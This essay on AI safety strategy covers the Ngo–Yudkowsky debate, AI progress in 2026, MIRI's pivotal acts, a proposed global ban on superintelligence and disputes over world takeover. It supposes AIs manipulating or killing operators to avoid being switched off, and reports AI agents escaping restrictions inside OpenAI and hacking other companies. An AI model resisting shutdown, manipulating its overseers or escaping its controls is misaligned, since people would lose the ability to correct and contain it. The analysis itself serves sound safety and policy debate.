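Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because attacking is easier than defending and partly because people would not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act.

### Could an AI understand science without pursuing goals?

Ngo's favourite candidate was alignment research. He asked Yudkowsky to consider an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Such an AI might understand the world much better than people do but be far less inclined to act on it.

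Ngo thought this was plausible because humans and AIs acquire their abilities so differently. Humans evolved under pressure to survive all day in a hostile environment and compete for power in a tribe. The genome also has little room for knowledge, so each child had to learn about the world almost from nothing. Ngo argued that these pressures made humans good at pursuing goals, and that an AI trained to answer science questions would face neither. Human brains have had hardly any evolutionary pressure to be good at science, so an AI as good as Einstein at physics should be easier to build than one equally good at seizing power.

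He also described an AI that learns to do experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might interpret the results brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing if somebody ran it for a month. Yudkowsky said that limiting an AI's attention in this way was among his tactics for reducing the danger, but he didn't trust such limits to hold exactly. As he recalled, researchers had trained one language model on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and found that it could handle about 4,000.

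Yudkowsky's broader answer was that the danger lies in the search for a solution, whatever does the searching. To solve a hard problem, a system has to find actions whose predicted results score well by some standard. He gave the example of a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but one of those outputs might well kill the people standing next to it, because dead people can't turn it off.

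Ngo then proposed a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. Given a situation and a goal, it would write a plan without trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer. But he argued that if its users described the real world to it, they would have the dangerous machine he had been talking about, with no change to its internals. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, pointed out that a planner is still different from an AI that carries out its plans. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought a single line of code could remove the difference.

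Suppose a hospital manager asks the planner how to keep at least a fifth of the beds free. The plan that scores best might be to send patients home too early. The planner has no goal of harming anyone, but patients will suffer if the manager follows the plan. The manager can see the problem by reading this plan, but nobody can check a plan that way if it is a design for molecular machinery that no human fully understands.

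Yudkowsky seems right that a plan can be dangerous without a dangerous planner. But the example also shows that Ngo's distinction is worth keeping, because a planner with no goals of its own has no reason to hide a flaw, influence the manager or prevent anyone from switching it off, so people can reject its bad plans and try again. Ngo hoped for an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

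How dangerous the thinking is depends on the task, and the two were closer on this point than they sometimes sounded. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might prove theorems at a superhuman level without pursuing goals in the world. He considered it riskier for an AI to analyse data from an experiment it had no part in, and riskier still for it to plan its own experiments, because it would have to work out how its actions affect the world. He thought alignment research was much riskier than any of these, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

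Each of them suspected the other of misjudging how closely abilities are linked. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know how theorem proving works will imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo thought ignorance could also make people lump different abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who had never heard of the visual and auditory parts of the brain would expect anything that sees to hear as well. (He also asked readers not to describe any of these points as his main argument, because he had raised them in response to what Ngo asked.)

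Soares traced the disagreement to two questions. The first was whether AIs would acquire a deep general ability that quickly makes them dangerous. The second was how easily people could end the acute risk period through politics or with AIs that lack this ability. Ngo said he needed to develop more concrete ideas about governance before he could argue the second question properly.

### What the AI of 2026 can do

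AlphaFold predicts protein shapes far better than any person, but this has not made it able to hold a conversation or plan an experiment. So narrow AIs can be both superhuman and safe, at least in some domains.

The biggest results of 2026 came from a different kind of system. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had received no extra training or special instructions for the subject. In September, another OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize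 Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

Similarly, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain values of a function, called its zeros, all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Anthropic reported in August that Claude had raised this to 67.2%. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis itself, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof.

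The same models are good at many other things. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results that a single model, GPT-6 Astra, produced in geometry, group theory, quantum complexity and several other fields, including lattice cryptography, which bases codes on hard problems about grids of points. The models that, by lc's account, were far better than lc at finding security flaws were also general, so neither codebreaking nor hacking required a separate model.

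These results support part of Yudkowsky's claim, made with his red and blue cars, that an AI trained for one task gains abilities at others. In 2026, developers get their best AIs for mathematics by training general models, and those models also turn out to be useful for breaking into computers. If the easiest way to build an AI that excels at one task is to build a general one, a team that insists on a narrow AI will probably be using an inferior method, which is a problem for most of the narrow proposals.

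The results are weaker evidence on whether skill at one task produces skill at another. A general model learns from a wide range of human writing before it gets good at proofs, so its knowledge of hacking may come from reading about hacking rather than from mathematics. AlphaFold, which learned only one task, shows no skill at others. Testing the claim properly would require training an AI on mathematics alone and seeing what else it could do.

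AI abilities are also still uneven. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says research mathematics mixes many skills, and suggests that AI may help people find known lemmas without helping them come up with good ideas. His main point holds, because a model can excel at one part of a subject and be ordinary at another, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture makes it hard to believe that models lack good ideas in general.

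In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected mathematics to take shallower thinking than science, and Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if AI could develop nanotechnology before it could keep up with the best human mathematicians. So far, AI has advanced in the order they expected. But Ngo also hoped that powerful AIs, like GPT-3, would lack the traits needed to pursue goals over long periods. Companies have since trained their models to work as agents on long tasks, because customers want the tasks finished, so most developers are no longer trying to build the harmless question-answerer he imagined.

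Yudkowsky's forecast about science is harder to score. He doubted that models built like GPT-3 would write correct scientific papers within a few years. If one did, he expected that it would have learned to think deeply during training and would no longer be safely shallow. So he can keep his view whether or not the papers appear, unless researchers find a way to measure how deeply a model thinks. The evidence so far is mixed. Models have gone well beyond the level of mathematics at which he began to worry, and no global catastrophe has followed, but he always expected danger to arrive most slowly in mathematics.

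None of the results has been pivotal. No project stopped because of them, and most had nothing to do with stopping anyone. Skill at finding flaws in software comes closest, because sabotage would require it, but several competing companies have it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported advances in mathematics in the same year, often within weeks of each other. A team that hoped to use a general model of this kind against its rivals would therefore have to act quickly, and the rivals would have models almost as good.

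## Can a pivotal act be done without advanced AI?

If a treaty or a programme to raise much smarter researchers can be a pivotal act, then a pivotal act does not by definition require a superintelligence. Someone could still argue that only a superintelligence would succeed, but they would have to defend claims about politics and biology, namely that treaties break down and that smarter researchers would arrive too late or do more harm than good.

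### Where the sources conflict

Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts has a separate entry for human intelligence enhancement, which doesn't mention AI. Another entry covers things a limited task AGI could do: upload humans, prevent hostile superintelligences, or develop nanotechnology that leads directly to something else on the list, such as enhancement. So an AI might help people enhance themselves, but the list doesn't require one.

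The explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* contradicts this. It says Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant acts that use powerful AI, so a human attack on a single AI laboratory wouldn't count by his definition, although it might in ordinary usage. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* appears to agree, since it says the few actors with AGI must use an AGI to carry out the pivotal act.

The laboratory example is poor evidence for the explainer's reading. An attack on one laboratory fails Arbital's test because every other project would continue, and it would still fail if an AI had planned it. The passage in *AGI Ruin* describes an emergency in which AGI already exists and Yudkowsky believes that people can't stop the other projects by themselves. If he is right, every act that would work in that emergency uses an AGI, but this is a conclusion about what works, not part of the definition. In the discussion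 under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a former MIRI researcher recalls that MIRI thought an AGI was necessary for a pivotal act. That MIRI held this as an opinion suggests that the definition hadn't already settled the question.

Other writers disagree about whether a pivotal act requires advanced AI. The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* treats the pivotal act as something the first aligned AI does, such as melting all GPUs. Because AI companies don't seem to be planning such an act, the post recommends global regulation of hardware and data instead. But a commenter under Andrew Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* compares unilateral pivotal acts with "multilateral" ones, which suggests that governments acting together could carry one out.

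Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also uses the term in the broader way. In the discussion under Dai's post, he described MIRI's campaign for an international ban on AI as work on a pivotal act, possibly to be followed by a programme to increase human intelligence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has written that he no longer thinks "AI-enabled pivotal acts" are the best path forward, which implies that a pivotal act need not use AI.

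Arbital's definition fits the broader usage, and it is the better guide because MIRI's researchers wrote it down. Whether either half of the programme Habryka describes would work is a separate question.

### Raising smarter researchers

By Arbital's standard, enhancement counts only if the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. The bar is probably so high because alignment may contain problems that today's researchers can't see. Dai calls these "illegible" safety problems and compares them to flaws in cryptography. Cryptographers have published security proofs that the whole field reviewed, then learned years later that the systems were insecure because a proof made a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Hiring more researchers of the same ability may not help much if they all miss the same assumption, but much smarter people might notice it.

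Dai argued as early as 2004 that MIRI, then under another name, might do more good by publicising the danger and studying human intelligence amplification than by trying to build a safe AI. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. In embryo selection, parents using IVF choose among embryos according to traits predicted from the embryos' genes. Dai also wanted to delay all significant AI projects until the children had grown up and could work on alignment.

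The delay is essential because a child conceived next year would probably not do useful research for about 25 years. At the 20% yearly risk in the earlier illustration, humanity would have a 0.4% chance of surviving until then. If a ban cut the risk to 1% a year, the chance would be about 78%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Dai, understands Yudkowsky to now believe that a halt might add a decade or two at most. A halt of that length would end while the oldest of these children were still in school or at university.

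Byrnes also doubts that more geniuses would help. In his view, most existing geniuses don't work on making AI safe, and as a group they have done more to advance dangerous AI. If new geniuses behaved the same way, all research would speed up together, and humanity would reach the same disaster sooner. He said his comment was about three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy.

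Byrnes sees little sign that cleverer people would recognise the danger and stay away from it. Among the people he observes, raw intelligence and good judgement about AI seem largely unrelated. He doesn't expect better leadership either, because millions of people are already smarter than Donald Trump or Sam Altman, and they don't run the United States or OpenAI. Parents might one day be able to select for personality as well as intelligence, but the science doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, Byrnes sees no reason to expect their choices to raise the ratio of truth-seekers to future AI entrepreneurs.

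This objection is strong against enhancement without any limits on AI, but weaker against Dai's proposal, because a working ban would stop the enhanced people from training dangerous systems while leaving them free to study alignment. But the ban would have to withstand cleverer opponents, some of whom might find ways to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips. Organisers could recruit enhanced people into alignment research, but they could not ensure before a child's birth that the child would choose that career.

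Enhancement also faces a taboo. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says that tens of thousands of people could carry out germline engineering, which changes the DNA that children inherit, but that scientists agreed not to and ostracise anyone who does. He finds this encouraging because it shows that a ban on dangerous AI could rely partly on shared disapproval and wouldn't need surveillance to catch every violator. The same disapproval could hinder an enhancement programme that edits genes. Embryo selection might meet less resistance because it doesn't change anybody's DNA, though a commenter on Dai's post expects the whole subject to make people's grandmothers "gasp and frown".

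### An international ban

MIRI now puts most of its effort into pushing for a ban on developing superintelligence. MIRI (2025) told donors that the world needs to stop the race to superintelligence and that this will take international coordination. One of its teams warns the public, and another helps policymakers work out a response. In a longer position statement, MIRI argues that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can still avert catastrophe. Bensinger likewise prefers agreements that ban dangerous technology, along with research to make humanity better able to use it one day.

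In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Bourgon explains how MIRI's draft agreement would work. The United States and China would first agree to stop certain research and all training runs above 10^24 computing operations, and would then bring in their allies. Companies already use more than that to train their largest models. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, and Bourgon doesn't want to stop self-driving cars or systems like AlphaFold.

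Owners would have to register any group of connected chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s, a common type of AI chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a group just under the threshold would take about two years at full speed to reach the limit. Governments could also track new chips fairly easily. Bourgon says three companies design the chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company.

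A country that signed the agreement might still cheat. The draft therefore lets one side demand access to a site it suspects, through "challenge inspections" borrowed from nuclear arms treaties. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless they connect to the internet every month to renew a licence. If a whole data centre disappeared from the network, inspectors would know which site to visit. Bourgon thinks most of the necessary hardware exists and the main remaining task is making it hard enough to tamper with. Some versions use a classifier, a program that recognises which kind of work a chip is doing, but none of them needs an AI that could be dangerous.

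Better algorithms are a harder problem. If they keep making training 44 times more efficient every seven years, the rate Ngo cited in 2021, governments would have to lower the limit to about 2 × 10^22 operations after seven years and 5 × 10^20 after fourteen to rule out the same models. An unregistered cluster could do the smaller amount of computing in about nine hours. At this rate, a ban on training alone would fail within a couple of decades, which is presumably why the draft also restricts research. Restricting research should slow progress, but Byrnes expects any ban to fail eventually because he thinks superintelligence depends more on good ideas than on computing power.

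Bourgon admits he doesn't know how to create the political will for an agreement, and his technical governance team has only six people. He hopes leaders will change their minds once they believe losing control of AI threatens them too. His example is Ronald Reagan, who was depressed by a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack and later negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bourgon believes the film made a difference, although it is hard to know what Reagan would have done without it.

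There have since been more direct warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another such warning.

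### Which halts would count?

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't limit the number of actors or how long they take, so a treaty involving many governments over many years can qualify if it improves humanity's chances enough.

Like the three-year halt in the earlier illustration, a two-year pause would barely change humanity's chance of survival, even if governments enforced it perfectly. Children selected as embryos on its first day would still be toddlers when it ended. A poorly enforced pause could do harm, because careful projects would stop while those that cheated caught up.

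The pause could still be pivotal if researchers solved alignment before it ended. Governments might also use the time to set up inspections for a permanent system. The permanent system would then provide most of the protection, and the pause would count as pivotal only if governments could not have created the system without it.

An enforced, indefinite ban on dangerous AI training is the clearest candidate for a pivotal act without advanced AI. The ban has to cover every country that could train a lethal system, and governments have to tighten it as algorithms improve and keep enforcing it after elections, wars and economic crises.

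Even a small remaining risk matters because the ban may have to last a long time. Suppose humanity needs 40 years, enough for enhanced children to grow up and spend 15 years working on alignment. The table gives the chance of surviving those 40 years at different levels of remaining risk.

| Yearly risk that remains under the ban | Chance of surviving 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 3% | 30% |
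| 5% | 13% |

Without a ban, at a yearly risk of 20%, the chance would be about 0.01%. On these assumptions, a ban that leaves a 1% yearly risk is clearly pivotal. A ban that leaves a 5% risk is a more doubtful case, but it would still save a great many lives in expectation and might well be the best policy available.

It also matters whether "indefinite" means "until it is safe to stop" or "for ever". A permanent ban would be like Arbital's joker, since it would rule out good superintelligences as well as bad ones. MIRI doesn't want that; Bourgon says that building a superintelligence people could steer would be the greatest thing humanity could do for its future, and he wants the ban to last until researchers understand the technology far better. The governments enforcing the ban would therefore need a way to recognise when researchers had reached that understanding, and a reason to give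 up their control at that point.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, though they also think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". An AI company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew, so human enhancement could allow more capable AI.

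The proposal would not count as a pivotal act in its present form. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to those that didn't. A company that refused to join could carry on as before. OpenAI argues for shared rules partly because it paused work on its most capable models in September and lost ground to competitors.

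OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said earlier that month that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Bourgon would welcome an agreement among companies but doesn't think it would be enough. It might break competition law, and governments would still have to deal with foreign companies that didn't join.

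Even if every company joined, the limits would have to measure the right thing. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But a company could further train a model with a permitted score to plan or use tools, which might make it much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The safeguards would also have to work at every limit. If companies pass ten limits, and each time there is a 95% chance that the safeguards are adequate, the chance of getting through all ten safely is about 60%. At 99% per limit, it is about 90%.

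The limits could be pivotal if governments made them binding on every project, inspected the projects, and stopped any that couldn't show its next system was safe. Governments would also have to set the first limit below the level at which a system could destroy the world. OpenAI wants to tie that limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which would be too late if a model could become lethal before monitoring failed. Under these conditions, the scheme would closely resemble MIRI's ban, except that companies could keep building more capable systems until they reached the first limit.

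## Does the term mean taking over the world with a superintelligence?

Arbital's definition doesn't mention superintelligence or conquest, and a treaty could satisfy it. But some people who know the subject well use "pivotal act" to mean taking over the world with a superintelligence. This is partly understandable, because MIRI once planned to build a superintelligence that would reshape the world, and people still argue about how much of that plan remained when its researchers began talking about pivotal acts.

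### People who read it as a takeover

According to Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, critics such as Critch and Christiano see MIRI's strategy as a plan to "build superintelligence and use it to take unilateral world-scale actions" that conflict with existing law. She agreed with them that the strategy looks hostile. Someone replied that the AI is "definitely not a superintelligence", because the aim is to find a plan that works with the least advanced AI possible.

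Kosoy already knew this. She answered that MIRI's AI would still be very superhuman in some domains, such as designing tiny robots, and that its developers would somehow confine it to those domains. A third participant had always taken the advice to mean using the least advanced superintelligence that can do the job. On this view, an AI that can design machines to find every GPU in the open world is a superintelligence, even if it can't reason about decision theory. All three seem to have had much the same machine in mind but disagreed about what to call it. That machine would not be an ASI in MIRI's "all capacities" sense.

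The forum user interstice gave a blunter version in July 2024, writing that until recently MIRI's default plan had basically been to "obtain god-like AI and use it to take over the world", and that "pivotal act" was the name for this. The comment was part of a discussion of Ngo (2024). *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argued that people working on AI safety tend to do things that increase their own power, whatever their motives, such as raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and trying to control which values AIs get. Interstice was replying to a reader who doubted that they were any worse than environmentalists. After reading a more careful history of MIRI's plans, interstice still thought the summary fitted the years 2016 to 2021, with some exaggeration, "but like, not that much".

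In 2025, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about AI, tied the term to the forecast that AI would jump suddenly to a single godlike superintelligence without needing much computing power. Some people were returning to this older expectation after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many. Barten wrote that everything would then depend on aligning that one system, and that the traditional proposal was for it to burn the world's GPUs, or subtly alter them so that nobody could train an AI on them. He had also assumed in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that an aligned superintelligence would carry out the act.

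Barten argued that if an AI destroyed existing chips, people would build new ones, especially if nobody had explained why they mustn't, so the AI would have to suppress humanity for ever. He therefore considers the traditional pivotal act "social, not technical". He is right that burning the GPUs once would not be enough, but "for ever" goes too far, since MIRI wanted the restrictions to last only until people had solved alignment.

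His own alternative also weakens the argument. He proposes a "gentle foom", in which an aligned superintelligence shows the world what it can do, explains the danger, harms nobody and switches itself off, leaving people free to regulate AI. This only works if people accept limits on AI after a frightening demonstration. If they would, a team that had melted the GPUs might not have to suppress them for long either. A commenter under Barten's earlier post had made a similar point: anyone who could prove they had secretly melted the GPUs with AI-designed nanotechnology would also have shown that the same AI without safeguards could kill everyone. (People might accept the lesson and still want to put the team in prison.)

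### People who say it means something smaller

In a comment on Ngo's post, Ruby, a regular writer on LessWrong, called interstice's description "grossly inaccurate". As Ruby understood it, MIRI wanted a safe, controllable AI just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Its operators could leave every government in place and run a system that melts any collection of GPUs above a certain size. Ruby thought that most people who hear of a plan to take over the world imagine a dictator who replaces governments, makes all the laws and takes everybody's resources, and that MIRI intended none of this.

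Eli Tyre, another participant, objected on historical grounds that MIRI's plan from 2016 to 2021 explicitly aimed to avoid unleashing godlike power. MIRI was looking for the least power that could do something otherwise impossible, while its earlier plan had called for as much power as physics allows. Tyre thinks the earlier plan did amount to taking over the world eventually, and that using the same words for the smaller plan obscures the difference.

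Under either reply, the smaller plan is still drastic by ordinary standards. Raymond Arnold, who had complained about loose uses of "pivotal act", did not think interstice's summary was grossly inaccurate. He credited MIRI with trying to be cooperative, but melting all the GPUs implies historically extreme power over the world, even if the people who have it use it as little as possible.

Others object to the assumption that one group must act against everybody else's will. One commenter wrote that there is "nothing inherently unilateral about pivotal acts", and that an international moratorium falls short only because the enforcement tools now available probably wouldn't keep it in place for long enough. On that view, governments could carry out a pivotal act together if they had better tools.

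### Four plans in twenty-five years

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming MIRI has always had one plan. A commenter in the same 2024 discussion divided MIRI's history into four phases, with approximate dates.

| Period | AI that MIRI hoped for | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | A "seed" AI that rapidly improves itself | Working out what is good and doing it |
| 2004–2016 | A sovereign superintelligence with humane goals | Gaining a decisive advantage and improving the whole universe |
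| 2016–2021 | A limited AGI under tight control | One pivotal act to stop rival projects |
| Since 2021 | None in the near term | MIRI campaigns for a global ban, and smarter humans later solve alignment |

In the first phase MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, wanted to build AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what is good and act on it. He has since disowned nearly everything he believed then. MIRI changed its plan after he realised that an AI can be extremely intelligent and still have terrible goals. The second plan was to work out the mathematics of an AI whose goals stay the same while it improves itself, and to give it the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

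The plan moved from a sovereign to a limited AGI between the second and third phases. According to the commenter, MIRI's researchers saw that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might produce AGI by fairly brute force, without anyone understanding much about how minds work. They concluded that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought, leaving no time to align an AI well enough to trust it with the universe. But there might be time to align a much weaker one well enough for a single job, with plenty of crude safeguards. So MIRI chose the smaller plan because it had become more pessimistic, not necessarily because it had decided the larger one was wrong.

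A commenter in a later discussion also put the switch at around 2016 but wasn't sure of the year. That estimate can't be far off, because Arbital's page on pivotal acts dates from 2015 and MIRI published its strategy for a minimal aligned AGI in 2017.

MIRI gave up the third plan when it no longer expected to solve even that much of alignment in time. One of its employees has called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. By 2024 MIRI was asking governments and AI laboratories to install an "off-switch" that would let them shut down AI development. The governments and laboratories, not MIRI, would decide whether to use it.

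The sovereign may still be the final step. The commenter guesses that the smarter humans in the fourth plan would solve alignment and then do roughly what MIRI wanted before 2016. If so, MIRI has changed its mind more about what should come first and who should build the sovereign than about where humanity should end up.

### The argument under Wei Dai's post

The most detailed exchange about this history took place in late 2025, under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* ("Friendly AI" is an old name for an AI with good goals). Dai originally wrote that MIRI had wanted its Friendly AI to "take over the world" to reduce "x-risks", meaning risks of extinction and similar catastrophes, and that people should have recognised this as a bad plan at the time.

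Byrnes asked whether Dai meant a task AI built to carry out a pivotal act. Habryka questioned whether the plan had been MIRI's main one. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and he remembered the plan as making technical progress on alignment, building a field of people who could help, and making the important decision-makers saner. He said things might have been different during the four or five years when MIRI kept most of its research confidential, a period he understood much less well.

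Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, then brought up task AGI and pivotal acts. In her view, MIRI was at least advising others to think seriously about taking over the world with an aligned AI, since it believed the world was doomed otherwise. She recalled colleagues discussing possible acts, such as melting all the GPUs, uploading people and developing nanotechnology. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, somebody told her the act had to be much bigger. Her colleagues also discussed "weak nanotech", but didn't believe it would be enough without an aligned task AGI.

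Taylor gave two reasons for thinking the plan would concentrate power. The first was Arbital's warning that a task AGI's users face a lasting temptation, whereas a sovereign's makers are tempted mostly during development, before they have special power. The second was that MIRI expected the first AGI to be so far ahead of its rivals that it could still outclass them if it were deliberately limited and very inefficient as a result. The people controlling such a system would be much more powerful than anyone else, even with most of its abilities switched off.

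Habryka objected that none of this showed MIRI meant to build the AI itself. MIRI had published its advice on the open internet for whoever might build such a system. He also didn't think Arbital's examples, such as uploading people or preventing hostile superintelligences, sounded like taking over the world. He sees an enormous moral difference between trying to take over the world and recommending these acts to someone who is going to build very powerful AI anyway, ideally someone as legitimate as possible. He often recommends them himself, although he thinks attempting one would be "terribly reckless" and that nobody is on course to do it with any confidence.

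His point about the examples is convincing for uploads but less so for preventing all hostile superintelligences, because there Arbital specifies the result and leaves the method open. Arbital says the method should cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage", a condition nobody would need to set for a treaty. Stopping every project whose owners want to continue requires power over those owners, whatever that power is called.

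Taylor replied that Habryka was arguing against something she hadn't said. She thought MIRI had encouraged pivotal acts in general, but that it was unclear how far MIRI had meant to carry one out itself, partly because of the confidential research. Habryka couldn't rule out that MIRI had also planned to build such a system, but he thought it fairly unlikely. He still objected to people treating it as common knowledge.

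After talking to both of them, Dai changed the text to say that MIRI planned, in about 2013, "to build a world-altering Friendly AI". A footnote keeps the old wording and adds evidence that Taylor had found, an old passage saying that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai remarked that everybody on LessWrong had known this twelve years earlier, and now it took a search to establish it.

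Dai also explained that he was referring to his debates with Yudkowsky more than twelve years earlier, when the plan was to build the kind of AI later called a sovereign. He agreed with Taylor that a version of the plan using a limited task AI lasted well beyond those debates. He guessed that Habryka remembered something different because people at MIRI had different intentions, with Yudkowsky the most eager to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI.

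Dai's correction removed the claim that MIRI aimed to take over the world, but kept his argument that the plan would have given a small group "world-altering (or world-destroying) power" at some point.

### Superintelligence, dominance and who would act

People who call a pivotal act a takeover usually combine three claims: that the act needs a superintelligence, that it makes whoever carries it out dominant over everyone else, and that MIRI meant to do it itself. Each claim can be true without the others, as a few cases show.

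| Plan | Needs an ASI? | Who gains power over others? | Did MIRI mean to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign with humane goals | Yes | The AI, acting on goals its makers chose | Yes, at least until 2011 |
| Limited AGI that destroys GPUs | No, if its abilities stay uneven | Whoever operates the AI | Unclear |
| Barten's gentle foom | Yes, as he describes it | Nobody, if the AI really switches itself off | No |
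| International ban | No | Governments | No, it campaigns for one |

Taylor's recollection is good evidence that MIRI thought its pivotal acts needed an AGI, but not that they needed an ASI, an AI better than humans at everything. Kosoy, who used the word "superintelligence", agreed that MIRI had a more restricted machine in mind. Barten's scenario involves an ASI because, if AI jumps straight from modest ability to godlike superintelligence, nobody will ever have a limited AGI to use for the act. This forecast about which AIs will exist is little evidence of how much ability the act requires.

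The critics have a stronger case about dominance, at least when the act is unilateral and other people oppose it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Ngo's post that any plan to use AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI is, by normal standards, an extraordinary seizure of power. He said the team would start with something close to terrorism and might quickly have to move on to insurrection when its government tried to make it hand over the AI. Shlegeris agreed that being able to defy every government, including one's own, falls a little short of trying to take over the world, but he called it "pretty world-takeover-adjacent".

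Ruby accepted that phrase as fair, but argued that a team could be able to take over the world without doing so, much as a country with nuclear weapons doesn't have to use them. Interstice imagined the team blocking AI projects, keeping its military supremacy, and getting existing governments to cooperate through a mixture of trade and coercion, in "a feudal arrangement" with a very small central power. Ruby thought this either didn't count as taking over the world or was a very unusual case of it. They largely agreed on what the team would be able to do, but disagreed about whether enforcing only one rule counts as ruling the world. Most governments would probably say it does if the rule applied to them and they hadn't agreed to it.

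Some acts would need less coercion. The uploaded monitors preferred in a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* would destroy far less property than melting GPUs, but would still let somebody enter any laboratory in the world. Human intelligence enhancement, which is also on Arbital's list, would give its organisers no direct power over anyone. Some pivotal acts, including the most famous one, therefore involve dominance, but not all do.

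There is strong evidence that MIRI intended in its early years to build a friendly AI itself. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky says his job is first to work out how to build one and then to build it. He sums up the reasoning behind the Singularity Institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." But MIRI was still in its sovereign phase then, so the video doesn't settle what it intended once it was aiming for a limited AGI.

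People have tried to fill that gap by reasoning about MIRI's character. Habryka compared judging modern MIRI by its early plans to predicting a president's actions from their high-school essays. He expected Yudkowsky to insist on public commitments about what the AI would be used for, so that whoever built it could not simply take over the world. Tyre thought the comparison too strong, because he saw clear continuity in MIRI's outlook and knew of no statement by MIRI that acting alone would be wrong. If MIRI somehow had an AI that it could prove would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, Tyre expected MIRI to switch it on.

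Tyre accepted Byrnes's correction that Yudkowsky has always wanted somebody to switch on such an AI eventually, but wouldn't mind who did it and no longer thinks that building it himself is the most likely route. This makes MIRI look less hungry for power, though perhaps not to outsiders. Tyre compared the position to that of communists who say they don't care who builds the AI as long as it follows Marxist doctrine. He sees MIRI's target as more open-minded than that, since it is based on what people would want instead of a dictated answer, but he doesn't expect everyone to find this reassuring.

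None of these arguments shows what MIRI would have done between 2016 and 2021 if its research had succeeded. The known facts are consistent with three possibilities: MIRI hoped to build the AI itself, it hoped to hand a design to somebody else, or its members disagreed.

It may also matter less than both sides assumed. One participant compared MIRI to a blacksmith who isn't seeking power himself but forges a sword for a customer who wants to kill the king. Habryka similarly described MIRI as designing an institution that other people would run. Ngo thought this debate missed his point. The king's guards would probably arrest the blacksmith along with the customer. Outsiders can't check why somebody is accumulating power, so they respond to the power itself, and a promise to use it only for a pivotal act does little to calm them.

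### How the confusion distorts the debate

How people define the term affects how they judge MIRI's record. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* makes five objections to MIRI's old plan. The plan relied on MIRI's own untested theory of ethics, and a small team could easily have missed hidden safety problems. The plan would have given a few people enormous power, most of the world would not have agreed to it, and it inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

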